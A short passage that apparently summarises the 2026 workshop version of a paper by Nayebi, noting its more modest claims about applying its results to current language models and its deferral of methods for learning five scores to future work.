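In the version published at a 2026 workshop, Nayebi keeps the same assumptions but is more modest about their use. Nayebi writes that the results are not a ready-to-use solution for current language models and leaves methods for learning the five scores to future work.
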